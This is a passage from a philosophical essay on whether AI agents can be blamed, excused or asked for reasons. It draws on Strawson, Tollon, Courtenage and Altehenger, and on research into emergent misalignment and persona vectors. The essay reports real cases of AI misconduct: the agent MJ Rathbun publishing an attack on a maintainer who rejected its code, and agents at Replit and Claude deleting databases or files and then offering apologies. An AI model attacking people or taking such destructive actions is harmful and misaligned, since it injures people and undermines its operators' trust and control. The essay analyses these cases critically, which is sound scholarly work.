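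MJ Rathbun's file included the line "Your a scientific programming God!", advice not to "stand down" when in the right, an instruction to champion free speech, and a rule against being an "asshole". Shambaugh thinks the agent responded in line with this file. The plea that "it wasn't itself" is false if "it" refers to the persona, because MJ Rathbun was being what the file described. The plea might be true of the underlying language model, if that model rarely behaves like this under other instructions. But the operator was rotating several models, so the persona was more constant than the underlying model.

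The file was also fairly mild. Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training, only a plain description of a character. A person who turned vicious after being told to have strong opinions would not get far by claiming to have been somebody else. (The same would be true of a model, if such a small change were enough to bring the behaviour out regularly.)

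It's also uncertain who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound human, while others read like AI writing. The operator did not know when two of the most combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh suspects the file mixes the operator's lines with the agent's own edits. If the agent added the combative lines, it is harder to treat the persona as something a hypnotist put there. But random drift in a text file isn't obviously the same as forming one's own character.

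### Training and incapacity

Strawson's list of lasting conditions includes "His mind has been systematically perverted". For an AI system, this would mean that its training had corrupted it. The plea makes most sense if there was something to corrupt, as when someone trains a well-behaved model further on abusive material. There's no evidence of that here. Ordinary training doesn't pervert a model's mind, because before training the model has no mind and is just a network of numbers that produces gibberish.

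A plea of standing incapacity would be true if the system lacked what the reactive attitudes require, regardless of what it did on this occasion or who told it to. Commenters on Shambaugh's second post argued along these lines. One considered such agents victims, and another told him that there was "NO ONE THERE". These views resemble the two main philosophical arguments for not blaming machines, which come from Simon Courtenage and Fabio Tollon.

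### What an excuse concedes

Excusing an agent with "It didn't know" implies that resentment would have been appropriate if the agent had known. Nobody asks whether a hailstone meant to dent a car, because the answer would not change how anyone should feel about the hailstone. Excusing a machine therefore implies that it is the kind of thing one could fittingly resent, which is what a full exemption rules out.

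The same words can also diagnose a fault. An engineer who says that a navigation system "didn't know" about a closed road would not start resenting the system on discovering that it had the right map all along. The response to the Replit deletion also treated the system as a product to fix, and the question of forgiving it didn't come up. According to SFist (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", offered a refund and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

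One can also argue that a machine is exempt and that, even if it weren't, it would be excused because it didn't know. The two claims are consistent, but the excuse is unnecessary if the exemption holds.

Shoemaker's division of responsibility into kinds makes the concession smaller than it first appears, because an excuse presupposes only the kind of responsibility at issue. If a machine could have a character but could not be accountable, resentment would never be fitting, but "It wasn't itself" would still be worth saying because it would bear on whether the attack reflected the machine's character. A partially exempt agent would need excuses for some responses and not for others.

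We also still expect certain things of people we excuse. Tollon borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we expect him to feel remorse or regret, and perhaps to apologise to the family and try to console them. We would expect none of this from an exempt agent such as a baby.

AI agents now produce the words we would expect from the driver. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked", which sounds like a plea that it wasn't itself. Claude told Baude "You're right to be angry" and blamed the deletion on its own carelessness, which is closer to a confession. But these statements are poor evidence that there was any panic or carelessness, because a model trained on a vast number of human apologies can produce a suitable one whatever caused the deletion.

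### Tollon's case for a full exemption

Tollon argues that AI systems are "the wrong kind of agent" for responsibility, at least for now, and that they are exempt in all three of Shoemaker's senses. He accepts Shoemaker's requirements for responsibility in each sense but denies that AI systems meet them.

On attributability, Tollon says current AI cannot care about anything, and any values it seems to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed it. He concludes that AI systems have no character for us to admire or disdain. People who say their car is refusing to start on purpose know they don't mean it, and Tollon thinks similar remarks about AI are no better.

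On answerability, Tollon distinguishes explanations from justifications. An explanation describes how a system reached an output, for instance which features of a scan led a diagnostic program to flag a tumour. A justification appeals to standards outside the system to show that the output was appropriate. Tollon holds that AI can offer only technical explanations and has no judgement that anyone could assess as good or bad. He allows that machines might have what Daniel Tigard calls technological answerability, the capacity to recognise a demand for answers and respond to it. For example, Netflix could tell you that it recommended a programme because of what you had watched before. Such answers might satisfy users, but Tollon worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in the design.

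His argument about accountability has two parts. He says existing AI can't weigh other people's interests, so it can't show poor regard for anyone. It also can't take up the victim's perspective, as an angry victim demands, because it can't take up any perspective. If his phone fails as he is about to buy running shoes, he may well be angry about missing a bargain, but he thinks it would be absurd to want revenge on the phone.

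Tollon's paper came out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, and his examples are recommendation systems, diagnostic tools, self-driving cars and phones. His premise that AI can provide only technical explanations is now the most dated. It was true of a program that ranked television shows, but MJ Rathbun produced a page of argument about fairness and prejudice, appealing to standards well outside its own workings. The argument may not have reflected any judgement, but Tollon can no longer rule out judgement by pointing to the kind of output that machines give.

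Tollon's claim that AI cannot weigh interests is partly out of date. A film recommender represents people's interests only as a prediction of what they will watch, whereas a language model can describe how a decision would affect each person involved and change its advice accordingly. Tollon could reply that this falls short of taking those people seriously. The claim that a system's values come from its designers and deployers is also harder to apply to an agent that can rewrite its own instructions, although people gave it that ability.

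The premises that AI cares about nothing and has no perspective don't depend on the technology of 2022 in the same way. Better conversational ability doesn't refute them, but Tollon gives little argument for them, and he says his case doesn't depend on whether machines could ever be conscious. His conclusion may still be right for all three kinds of responsibility, but for today's systems each part needs its own defence, and the part about answerability needs a new one.

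### Courtenage on design as manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, credits machines with more than the previous argument does but still concludes that we should not hold them responsible. He starts with companies, which we hold responsible even though they are not conscious. He lists three conditions for responsibility: control over one's action, an intention to perform it, and knowledge of what one is doing and what harm will follow. Intelligent machines seem to meet these conditions in much the way companies do. They rank possible actions and choose among them, they represent the world and a goal, and a designer can give them a concept of harm.

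Courtenage thinks that machines nevertheless fail the condition of control. He compares two ways of interfering with someone's choices. In the first, X secretly blocks every option that would not hurt Z but lets Y choose among the rest, such as stealing Z's money or damaging Z's reputation. Y can still be responsible, since Y may have wanted to hurt Z. In the second, X tampers with Y's mind so that Y can't conceive of leaving Z alone. Y is then not responsible, because the intention came from X. The philosopher Robert Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for this sort of manipulation, in which the victims do what they want but someone else has arranged for them to want it.

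Courtenage argues that design has the same effect on a machine. It fixes what the machine seeks and how it decides, without the machine's knowledge. He calls this "a permanent excusing exception". The exception doesn't cover companies, because their members have wills that the founders did not design and can change company policies for reasons of their own.

He considers two ways a machine might escape as well. It might choose partly at random, but its designer chose that randomness for it, whereas a person who decides by throwing dice has chosen to use them. It might rewrite its own code, but it would judge any change by the standards it started with. On this view, MJ Rathbun's edits to its own file would not make the resulting persona its own.

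Strawson's excuses cover single incidents, but Courtenage's excuse is permanent and covers everything a machine does, so it works as an exemption. It still has the structure of an excuse, because he thinks machines can choose, intend and know what they are doing, and lack only a will free of someone else's control. The closest of Strawson's pleas are that the agent was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion and that the agent's mind has been systematically perverted.

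The comparison with manipulation is weakest where it relies on the victim's earlier will. Y had a will of his own until X tampered with it, so we can say that the intention to hurt Z is not really Y's. A machine has no earlier will for its design to override. Courtenage can reply that someone who had every desire implanted from birth would be worse off than Y. That may be right, but the objection would then be that the machine's will came from others, rather than that anyone interfered with it, and everyone's will comes from others to some extent.

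### Robert Harris and the formation of people

Robert Harris, the murderer whose case Shoemaker takes from Watson, is the obvious human test. Watson's "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987) describes how Harris's sister remembered him as the most sensitive of the children, a boy who cried over *Bambi* and whose mother pushed him away when he wanted affection. As an adult, he was so callous that other prisoners on death row loathed him. If having a will formed by others were enough to excuse a person, learning about this childhood should end our outrage, but for most readers it does not.

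Watson thought that readers' sympathy and outrage toward Harris were both appropriate but didn't form a coherent attitude, whereas Shoemaker sees no conflict between them. On either view, Harris's childhood explains how he became cruel without making the cruelty any less his. Watson added that readers may think they could have turned out the same way, which makes it harder to condemn Harris from a distance.

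Courtenage could answer that nobody designed Harris. His parents had no plan to raise a murderer, while engineers build machines to achieve particular goals. It is unclear why this difference should matter so much. A child whose parents deliberately raise him to hate outsiders has no less control over his upbringing than a child who picks up the same hatred from neglect and bad company. We might blame the parents more in the deliberate case, but that is no reason to blame the son less.

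Courtenage's better answer is that influence comes in degrees. He cites Michael Garnett's view that teachers and others shape all of us, but that we can still be free enough to be responsible if their influence is weak enough. Courtenage accepts that the same might be true of a machine if its design influences it weakly enough. His example is a robot that has to learn how to achieve its general goal of making people happy by being happy itself. He doesn't say how weak the influence must be, and he denies that artificial general intelligence would automatically qualify.

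This exception may apply to more machines than Courtenage expected. He had in mind systems such as a program that classifies faces at borders, which cannot decide to stop. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, write a blog and manage its own reminders. Nobody seems to have told it to attack a maintainer, and the operator claimed not to know why it did. Judged by how specific its goals were, this looks like fairly weak design. But the extent of the influence was far greater than any parent's, since training sets every number in a language model and an operator can rewrite its instructions overnight. Courtenage would have to say which of these his threshold measures. If it measures the specificity of the goals, some present-day agents may no longer have his excuse. They keep it if the extent of the influence is what matters, but he would still need to explain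 why Harris isn't excused too.

Harris is still not a model for a divided attitude to machines. The sympathy in his case is for a child who suffered and might have grown up differently, and a language model has no such childhood. People are also unlikely to read about MJ Rathbun and think they might have become like it. The outrage depends on whether Harris had the capacities that accountability requires. His case shows only that a bad history does not by itself cancel responsibility, so an argument for exempting machines has to rest on what they are like now.

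### Victims who cannot settle what to feel

Tollon points out that people may stay angry after learning that their anger is unfitting. Andrew Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, argues that people partly make sense of an injury by adjusting their reactive attitudes as they find out more about who caused it and why. Victims of AI systems may also be unable to tell which attitudes to keep and which to drop. Rebera calls the resulting injury hermeneutic harm, and thinks it can occur even if a human is responsible.

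Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, define hermeneutic harm as emotional and psychological pain from a prolonged inability to make sense of events in one's life. It is a secondary harm, like trauma after a mugging. They cite Babalwa Mhlauli, whose father was murdered under apartheid and who told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, "We do want to forgive, but we don't know whom to forgive." They also argue that technical explanations will often not help. In one of their examples, a bank's AI system rejects a business owner's loan application, and the bank sends her a huge data file that she can't interpret. Even after meeting the bank's technical staff, she still doesn't know why she was rejected.

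The mechanism is plausible, but the real victims they cite were harmed by people, and most of their AI cases are imagined. They also allow that a victim can sometimes make sense of an event by putting it down to bad luck, though this explains very little. Someone who lost files to a faulty program could presumably do the same.

For days after MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, wrote about Shambaugh by name, nobody claimed it, and even after the operator did, Shambaugh had several explanations to choose between. If the operator ordered the attack, it is fitting to resent the operator for malice. If the operator merely failed to supervise the agent, the complaint is about negligence. Shambaugh seems to have coped well and thinks the exact scenario matters little for the danger to the public, but it matters more to anyone in his position who wants to know whom to resent and for what.

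An apology from the agent can add to the difficulty. Claude told Baude that he was right to be angry, but if Tollon is correct, Claude is not a fitting target for that anger.

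## Judging a machine's character without holding it to account

Someone who accepts that anger at a machine is unfitting may still want to call the machine reckless or spiteful. People often judge each other this way without anger. Altehenger and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in which two people discuss a coming strike in France. One faults the lorry drivers for being greedy, and the other faults the management for being stingy, but neither needs to be upset about it. Altehenger and colleagues use the term "attributability blame" for this kind of response, which combines a negative judgement of an agent's character with disapproval of the act, but involves no anger, resentment or indignation. They argue that some existing or near-future AI systems are fitting targets of it.

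Attributability blame can do several things that people usually want from blame. When we call an act cruel, we protest it by making clear to others and to ourselves that we don't accept it. We also signal that we hold certain values and are willing to criticise those who violate them. And we can start a conversation about whether the act was wrong, with whoever did it or, if that is impossible, with other people. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue separately that blaming AI systems can serve many of the same functions as blaming humans.

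Altehenger and colleagues accept that these are only reasons why blame is useful, and that a protest can be useful whether or not its target has a character. But they also ask whether the blame would be fitting, so they have to show that a machine's conduct can express what the machine cares about or fails to care about.

### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives an SUV taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that obeying traffic rules is usually profitable, but that breaking them can be faster when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. His passengers are deep in conversation and nobody will find out, so Travis runs the man over.

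Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is also to maximise profit, and it has learned the same things about traffic rules. While monitoring its passengers and surroundings, it detects a man lying in the lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to reach its goal, and runs him over.

Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues think we should call Tesber ruthless too, unless someone can point to a relevant difference. The obvious candidate is that Travis literally doesn't care about the man, whereas "Tesber doesn't care" is a metaphor. They respond by explaining what not caring amounts to and arguing that Tesber fits the description.

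But the two cases are less alike than they look. Travis presumably knows what it is to be hurt and disregards this for a fare, whereas Tesber weighs only profit, like Psychlops, the single-minded creature that Talbert considers too simple to be malicious. Altehenger and colleagues can agree with Talbert about malice, because they accuse Tesber only of lacking good will. But we usually call someone ruthless for disregarding something he could have taken into account, so they also need to show that Tesber could, in some sense, have cared about the man.

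### From caring to desire

Their account of blameworthiness comes from Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's book *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this account, caring about something means desiring it intrinsically, or for its own sake. People show ill will when they act from an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad. They show a lack of good will when they act as they do because they have no intrinsic desire for something right or good. Either is enough to make them blameworthy. The missing desire need not be for goodness in general, because a desire to avoid killing people, for instance, is a desire for part of what is right.

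Whether Tesber can have intrinsic desires depends on what a desire is. Altehenger and colleagues argue that a machine could have them under each of four theories of desire, though they are least confident about the last.

| Theory | What it is to desire something | Why Tesber might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist | Being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | It does whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit |
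| Teleofunctionalist | Having an internal state whose function is to cause such behaviour | Design or learning can give a state that function |
| Reward | Having a learning system that responds to it as a reward | Representing a profit strengthens the processes that led to it |
| Phenomenological | Being disposed to feel pleasure at it | Nobody yet knows which physical systems have feelings |

Arpaly and Schroeder themselves hold the reward theory. Altehenger and colleagues illustrate it with Louis, who is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing the smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal. The signal strengthens the link between seeing that step and making that response, so he is more likely to do it again. According to the reward theory, Louis's intrinsic desire for people to smile at him consists in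 his learning system being set up this way. Reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward, has a similar structure. If Tesber learns this way and profit is the reward, Tesber intrinsically desires profit.

The reward theory fits the taxi better than it fits a language model. Developers do use reinforcement learning on language models, but the reward usually comes from a separate program or a human rater, and the model's internal numbers normally stay fixed once people are using it. Such a model has no learning signal when things go well, so on the reward theory it would have desires only during training, if at all. The functionalist theory avoids this problem because a disposition can outlast the training that produced it, so it is probably the better basis for an argument about present-day language models.

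In the case as described, Tesber wants only profit on the road, so it lacks a desire to avoid killing people. It is harder to show that this lack explains what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that the crops would not have failed if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain a bad harvest by the absence of aliens. A lack of rain does explain it, because rain could easily have come. They conclude that an absence explains an event only if the missing thing would have made a difference in a nearby possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone. Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber meets this condition, because its designers could easily have given it the missing desire, or it could have learned it, and then it would have stopped.

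On this account, a healthcare robot that intrinsically desires to relieve suffering shows some good will when that desire explains its actions, while a combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in combat is to kill people shows ill will.

### Toddlers, intuitions and engineered values

Altehenger and colleagues argue that the account doesn't make small children and dogs blameworthy, even though both lack many desires for what is right. On their view, a toddler or a dog is biologically unable to have a desire as sophisticated as the desire to avoid killing people. There is no nearby possible world in which either has this desire, so its absence doesn't explain their conduct.

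This answer awkwardly implies that some psychopaths aren't blameworthy. Suppose a man's brain makes him incapable of caring whether other people live. He doesn't care in any nearby world, so his indifference wouldn't explain what he does, and he would be no more blameworthy than the dog. Yet Altehenger and colleagues say that several prominent philosophers consider psychopaths blameworthy in this sense. They could still blame a psychopath who wants to hurt people, but not one who is indifferent. It is also odd that being easy to reprogram should help make a machine blameworthy. If anything, a trait that an engineer can easily replace seems less the machine's own. Their fallback is better. They say that blaming toddlers and dogs in this sense would matter less than it sounds, because it doesn't license punishment.

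Many people will find it absurd to blame a machine. Altehenger and colleagues reply that their claim is modest, since they do not say that any machine deserves punishment. They add that if the conclusion is absurd, then either a serious account of blame or some influential theories of desire must be false, which would be worth knowing. That is fair, but it is no reason to accept the conclusion. A reader who is sure that Tesber isn't ruthless can infer instead that caring requires more than a desire of this kind.

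Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä (2019) object, much as Courtenage does, that robots are like victims of manipulation because engineers set their goals and values. Altehenger and colleagues answer that whether someone is ruthless doesn't depend on how he became so. If evil neuroscientists made Travis ruthless, it may be unfair to punish him, but he is still ruthless. This is their best answer, and it agrees with what most readers think about Robert Harris. But it assumes that the trait has become Travis's own. If the neuroscientists had made him ruthless for only one evening, his friends would say that he hadn't been himself. So it matters how stable a machine's apparent traits are.

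### The case against machine cares

Tollon claims that any values an AI system seems to have come from the people who designed and deployed it. Gudmunsen (2023) similarly argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems are generally not autonomous and so can't be responsible, though some special kinds of design might avoid the problem. Taken broadly, this objection also applies to humans, since everyone's values come partly from other people. A narrower version is that a machine's values are really its owner's, as a rigged scale shows the butcher's dishonesty. This version applies to few if any humans. It is plausible for Tesber, since the profit presumably goes to the taxi's owner, but less plausible for the attack on Shambaugh, which nobody seems to have wanted, if the operator's account is true.

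Joseph Keshet, in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models' states are about anything in their own right. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard has a thought about the yard, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the number is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Philosophers call the first kind of aboutness intrinsic intentionality and the second derived. Keshet argues that language models have only the derived kind, because they learn statistical relations among words without access to what the words stand for. A desire has to be about something, so if he is right, these models don't literally want anything.

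Keshet replies to functionalists that having the right causal organisation doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. But that doesn't show that they mean nothing to it, and most of his evidence describes how the models work. A description of neurons firing would leave out meaning too. His account of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn only to predict the next word of existing text and never generate their own text during training, but developers now routinely go further. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes how Meta, for example, also trained Llama 3.1 using answers sampled from the model and scored by a reward program. And a taxi with cameras and a steering wheel isn't confined to words, though Keshet thinks that current models that take in images or sound still rely mainly on text.

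Keshet also holds that a responsible agent must take its actions as its own and commit itself to them. He notes that a model may argue in one conversation that promises should be kept and defend breaking one in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions.

Requiring intrinsic intentionality excludes no human agents, since even a baby's desire for milk is about milk whatever anyone else thinks. Requiring commitment excludes toddlers, who can't stand by their actions in this way, and the woman with advanced dementia who is still kind to her visitors. But it seems fitting to admire her kindness, so commitment is more plausibly a condition for answerability or accountability than for attributability.

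A different objection is that caring involves feeling. Shoemaker defines cares as emotional dispositions, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2021) holds that algorithms have no desires or quality of will because they can't feel pleasure or pain. Altehenger and colleagues reject Véliz's view in a footnote, saying they lack the space to discuss it in detail. They defend the phenomenological theory's entry for machines only by arguing that we can't rule out that some AI systems have feelings. That is true, but it isn't enough to justify blame. If disapproval of Tesber's character is fitting only if Tesber has feelings, we need to know whether it has them to know whether the disapproval is fitting.

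Gudmunsen argues that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, because people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing whether non-humans are conscious. But a concept can have a condition that is hard to check, and Gudmunsen considers this objection.

Requiring only that an agent have feelings of some kind excludes hardly any human who can act. If it also required moral feelings such as guilt, it would exclude psychopaths, and then nobody could fittingly call them cruel. The weaker requirement is the most serious of these objections because it separates machines from people without changing our view of any of the human cases. Behavioural tests can't settle whether a machine meets it.

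### How consistent models' preferences are

Even if caring doesn't require feeling, it requires some constancy. Tesber is defined as always wanting profit, but one has to check whether real language models are that constant. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that the choices fitted a single ranking, more closely in larger models, and inferred that the models had developed values of their own.

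In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences hold up as the reasons for them get stronger. They took 100 statements from the earlier work and used a language model to write seven versions of each, with one valuable feature growing steadily stronger from version to version. Each version was then compared with the same 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent values should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, just as someone who prefers a small pay rise to an extra week's holiday should also prefer a large one.

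Across 16 model configurations, the choices kept this order in 59.5 percent of comparisons on average. Scores ranged from 10.1 percent for a model trained only to predict text to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, but letting a model reason first usually improved consistency.

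The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues didn't give it to people, who might also do badly. They found the models more consistent about life and species than about personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. That is plausible, but only four statements were about life and species, and only three about personal freedom.

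Newer models are very consistent on a simpler task. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and varied the wording, the order and irrelevant details. They estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two options. Over repeated runs, the standard deviation of this amount was less than 0.04 tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Claude's amount also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the offers appeared all together or one at a time.

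Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that much of this stability comes from arithmetic. Newer models more often work out that the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and take whichever option is worth more, and a calculation gives the same result however the question is worded. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) similarly reports that Claude models choosing between sooner and later rewards were perfectly coherent over periods of one to five years, but only because they applied a simple cut-off at ten years. Consistency isn't enough for a character, since a pocket calculator is perfectly consistent too.

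Some models took fewer risks on behalf of a person, which is more relevant to caring. Kimi K3 switched to the sure option 1.82 tokens earlier when the tokens were for a human than when they were for itself, and Opus 5 switched 1.10 tokens earlier. This would look like consideration for others in a person, but in a model it may instead be a pattern learned from human writing. GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choices no matter who would benefit.

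On the functionalist theory, someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this fairly directly. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted 94.4 percent of further choices. They then asked the models to write pieces such as essays and grant abstracts for a supposed competition. The models were told that if their entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. Judges who didn't know the outcome compared work done for one the model ranked high with work done for one it ranked low. Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. The models were capable of improving, since urging them to do their best produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time.

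This is good evidence that a model's forced choices often don't reflect desires, even by the functionalist's undemanding standard. However, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models, and another of their results favours the functionalist. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, beating entries with no cause attached only 40.5 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. An aversion that affects how well a model works is closer to a care than a stated preference is, although the mention of harm may just have disrupted the writing.

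### Personas and the effects of narrow training

A language model can play many characters, which makes it hard to say whose preferences it is expressing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how far the internal activity of three models moved from the pattern typical of their default character, the helpful assistant. The models stayed close to that pattern when helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, without anyone trying to cause this. *ContextEcho* (2026) also reports drift in long coding sessions, among 23 models from 10 organisations. The amount varied widely, and the experiment did not test every model on its own sessions.

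Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models two surveys about their view of the world, with ten repetitions. Each model's answers about whether the world is good, safe or interesting varied little between repetitions, and telling a model that it was a philosopher or a tax accountant hardly changed them. Its answers on the broader survey were easier to change. The instruction "You are a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes" changed many positions, especially on moral and social questions, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to play this part. A person might also answer in character if told to, so these shifts don't prove that a model has no outlook of its own. But a person eventually stops acting, whereas an operator's instructions may govern an agent for as long as it runs.

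Training experiments provide better evidence of something like traits. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6 percent of answers to a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course. One explanation is that the model had learned to write like an author who would secretly give someone insecure code, and such an author would be malicious about other things too.

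Researchers have looked for this sort of author inside the models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes how they extract "persona vectors" by recording a model's internal activity when it is told to be evil and when it is told to be kind, then taking the difference. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), how far training moves a model along such a vector correlates strongly with how much of the trait the model then shows.

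Other experiments intervene on these patterns directly. Nadaf found a pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model that was present before any harmful training. Training the model on narrow bad data led to misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time, but to none when Nadaf blocked the pattern throughout training. Adding the pattern to the model without this training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) worked with four models. They raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as much as 62 percent by strengthening single features, and also brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

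When we call someone callous, we expect the callousness to explain what he does in many different situations. An internal pattern that affects a model's answers on unrelated topics explains its behaviour in a similar way, which makes the pattern better evidence of character than survey answers are. But the mechanism remains uncertain. Blocking Nadaf's pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson. In Nadaf's runs, the security-course version led to at least as many misaligned answers as the plain insecure code, so it isn't settled how much apparent intent matters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that different kinds of narrow training can produce different misbehaviour, and that researchers still disagree about why the effects spread. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes models that misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training, which looks more like a conditioned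 response than a general trait.

Even a clean result would establish only a broad disposition. On a functionalist view of desire, having that disposition is much of what it means to care, but if caring requires feeling, the result is no evidence of caring. The pattern might also be the model's representation of a malicious character, as a novelist can understand a villain without sharing his aims. The functionalist can reply that a novelist doesn't act like the villain, whereas these models do give the bad advice.

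There is a reasonable case for attributing some traits to a model with particular training and instructions, provided that caring doesn't require feeling. The underlying model is a poor candidate for having a character, because training on a few thousand examples or adding a vector can make it behave like someone else. MJ Rathbun is a better candidate, because its personality file stays fairly constant even though its models change.

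### What the stance permits and withholds

Suppose MJ Rathbun did have a character in this sense. Shambaugh could then fittingly judge it spiteful and disapprove of its attack on him. He could also distrust it and warn other maintainers about it, although distrust doesn't require character, since we also distrust a wobbly ladder. If he calls the agent spiteful, he also expects it to behave badly in situations quite unlike a rejected code submission.

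Disdain is harder to justify, because Shoemaker ties it to emotional cares. Altehenger and colleagues don't assume that machines have emotions, and they argue only for judging the agent negatively and disapproving of it. Someone who relies on their argument can think badly of the agent but needs a further argument to disdain it. Similarly, patients could approve of the healthcare robot and think well of it, but gratitude would require more.

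The stance also involves no resentment, indignation or demand for an apology, and it doesn't justify punishment. An operator who rewrites the agent's personality file is managing the agent, as someone taking the objective stance would, and doesn't need to think the agent deserves the change.

Judging the machine doesn't excuse anyone else. Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber's designers or users may also be blameworthy, and that safety incentives and compensation for victims are still necessary. If a taxi company called its own car ruthless, it would still have to explain why it put such a car on the road.

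Smith and Talbert would reject this halfway position, because they accept only one kind of responsibility. Altehenger and colleagues assume that Smith and Talbert are wrong about this, and admit that their own account would have implausible implications if Smith and Talbert were right. Anyone who agrees with Smith and Talbert must either resent Tesber or withdraw the judgement that it is ruthless.

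## Asking a machine for its reasons

Shambaugh could judge MJ Rathbun spiteful from its blog post alone. He might also want to ask the agent why it attacked him rather than find out why he had closed its submission. This question is about the agent's judgement, so it concerns answerability. On Shoemaker's account, answerability requires the ability to see reasons against an act and weigh them with the reasons for it.

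### Reasons, causes and justifications

Suppose a landlord lets a flat to one of two applicants, and the other asks him why. He says her rival has a steadier income. She objects that her savings would cover two years' rent. He must either show why income matters more than savings or admit that he gave her savings too little weight. If he admits it, he should judge the next such case differently. To demand reasons from a person is therefore to ask them to cite the considerations they acted on, defend those considerations, and revise their judgement if the defence fails.

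Tollon's distinction between explaining an output and justifying it applies to people too. An explanation of the landlord's decision might include a bad night's sleep, but his solicitor could justify the decision very well without knowing how he reached it. Tollon points out that one can likewise justify a system's output without mentioning how the system works.

Neither is quite what the applicant asked for. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, says that people answer for their conduct by explaining their motivation and the good they saw in acting that way. Describing the events in their brains wouldn't do this, nor would a detached report like an eyewitness's. The reasons a person gives must therefore bear on whether the decision was right and be the ones that moved that person. If the landlord turned the applicant down because of her accent, his remarks about income might justify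 the choice, but they are a false answer to her question.

Language models write justifications easily, so a good justification is weak evidence that a model is answerable. The model may be arguing for a decision that something else produced, as a solicitor argues for a landlord's decision.

### Tigard on devices that answer

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, requires less than this, only that a machine recognise a demand for answers and respond to it. He calls this technological answerability. He accepts that machines don't have reasons as people do, and presents this capacity as a useful analogue of human answerability. He is concerned with what John Danaher calls the severance problem, that automation may cut the connection between what people do and what happens to them. In one of his examples, an elderly woman notices her lights dimming and asks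 her robotic assistant why. It replies that she sleeps better when night-time conditions begin at 19:00.

She could ask the manufacturer instead, but Tigard thinks it is better to ask the device, because people live with the devices and rarely meet the developers. He relies on Michael McKenna's view of responsibility as a conversation, in which someone acts, the person affected addresses them about it, and they then account for what they did.

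Tigard says people often accept an excuse, an apology or a bare acknowledgement instead of a precise reason. If you ask a friend why he always chews with his mouth open, "Because I need to breathe while eating" may be accurate, but "Sorry, I have a cold" is a better answer.

Tigard had to imagine such devices in 2021, whereas language models can now respond to almost any demand for an answer. But the friend's apology works because he knows he has a cold and can try to close his mouth. Claude's apology to Baude took the same form, but Claude may have made it without such knowledge. Tigard's examples assume that the device's answers are true, but a false answer can also satisfy a user.

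A true answer can also mislead by leaving things out. Tigard imagines asking a music app why it played a new band. It might reply that you seemed to like similar music, or that the record label had paid to reach listeners like you. Both could be true of the same song, and the company that designs the app decides which reason you hear. Tollon's worry that companies will use satisfying answers to gloss over their own choices applies here.

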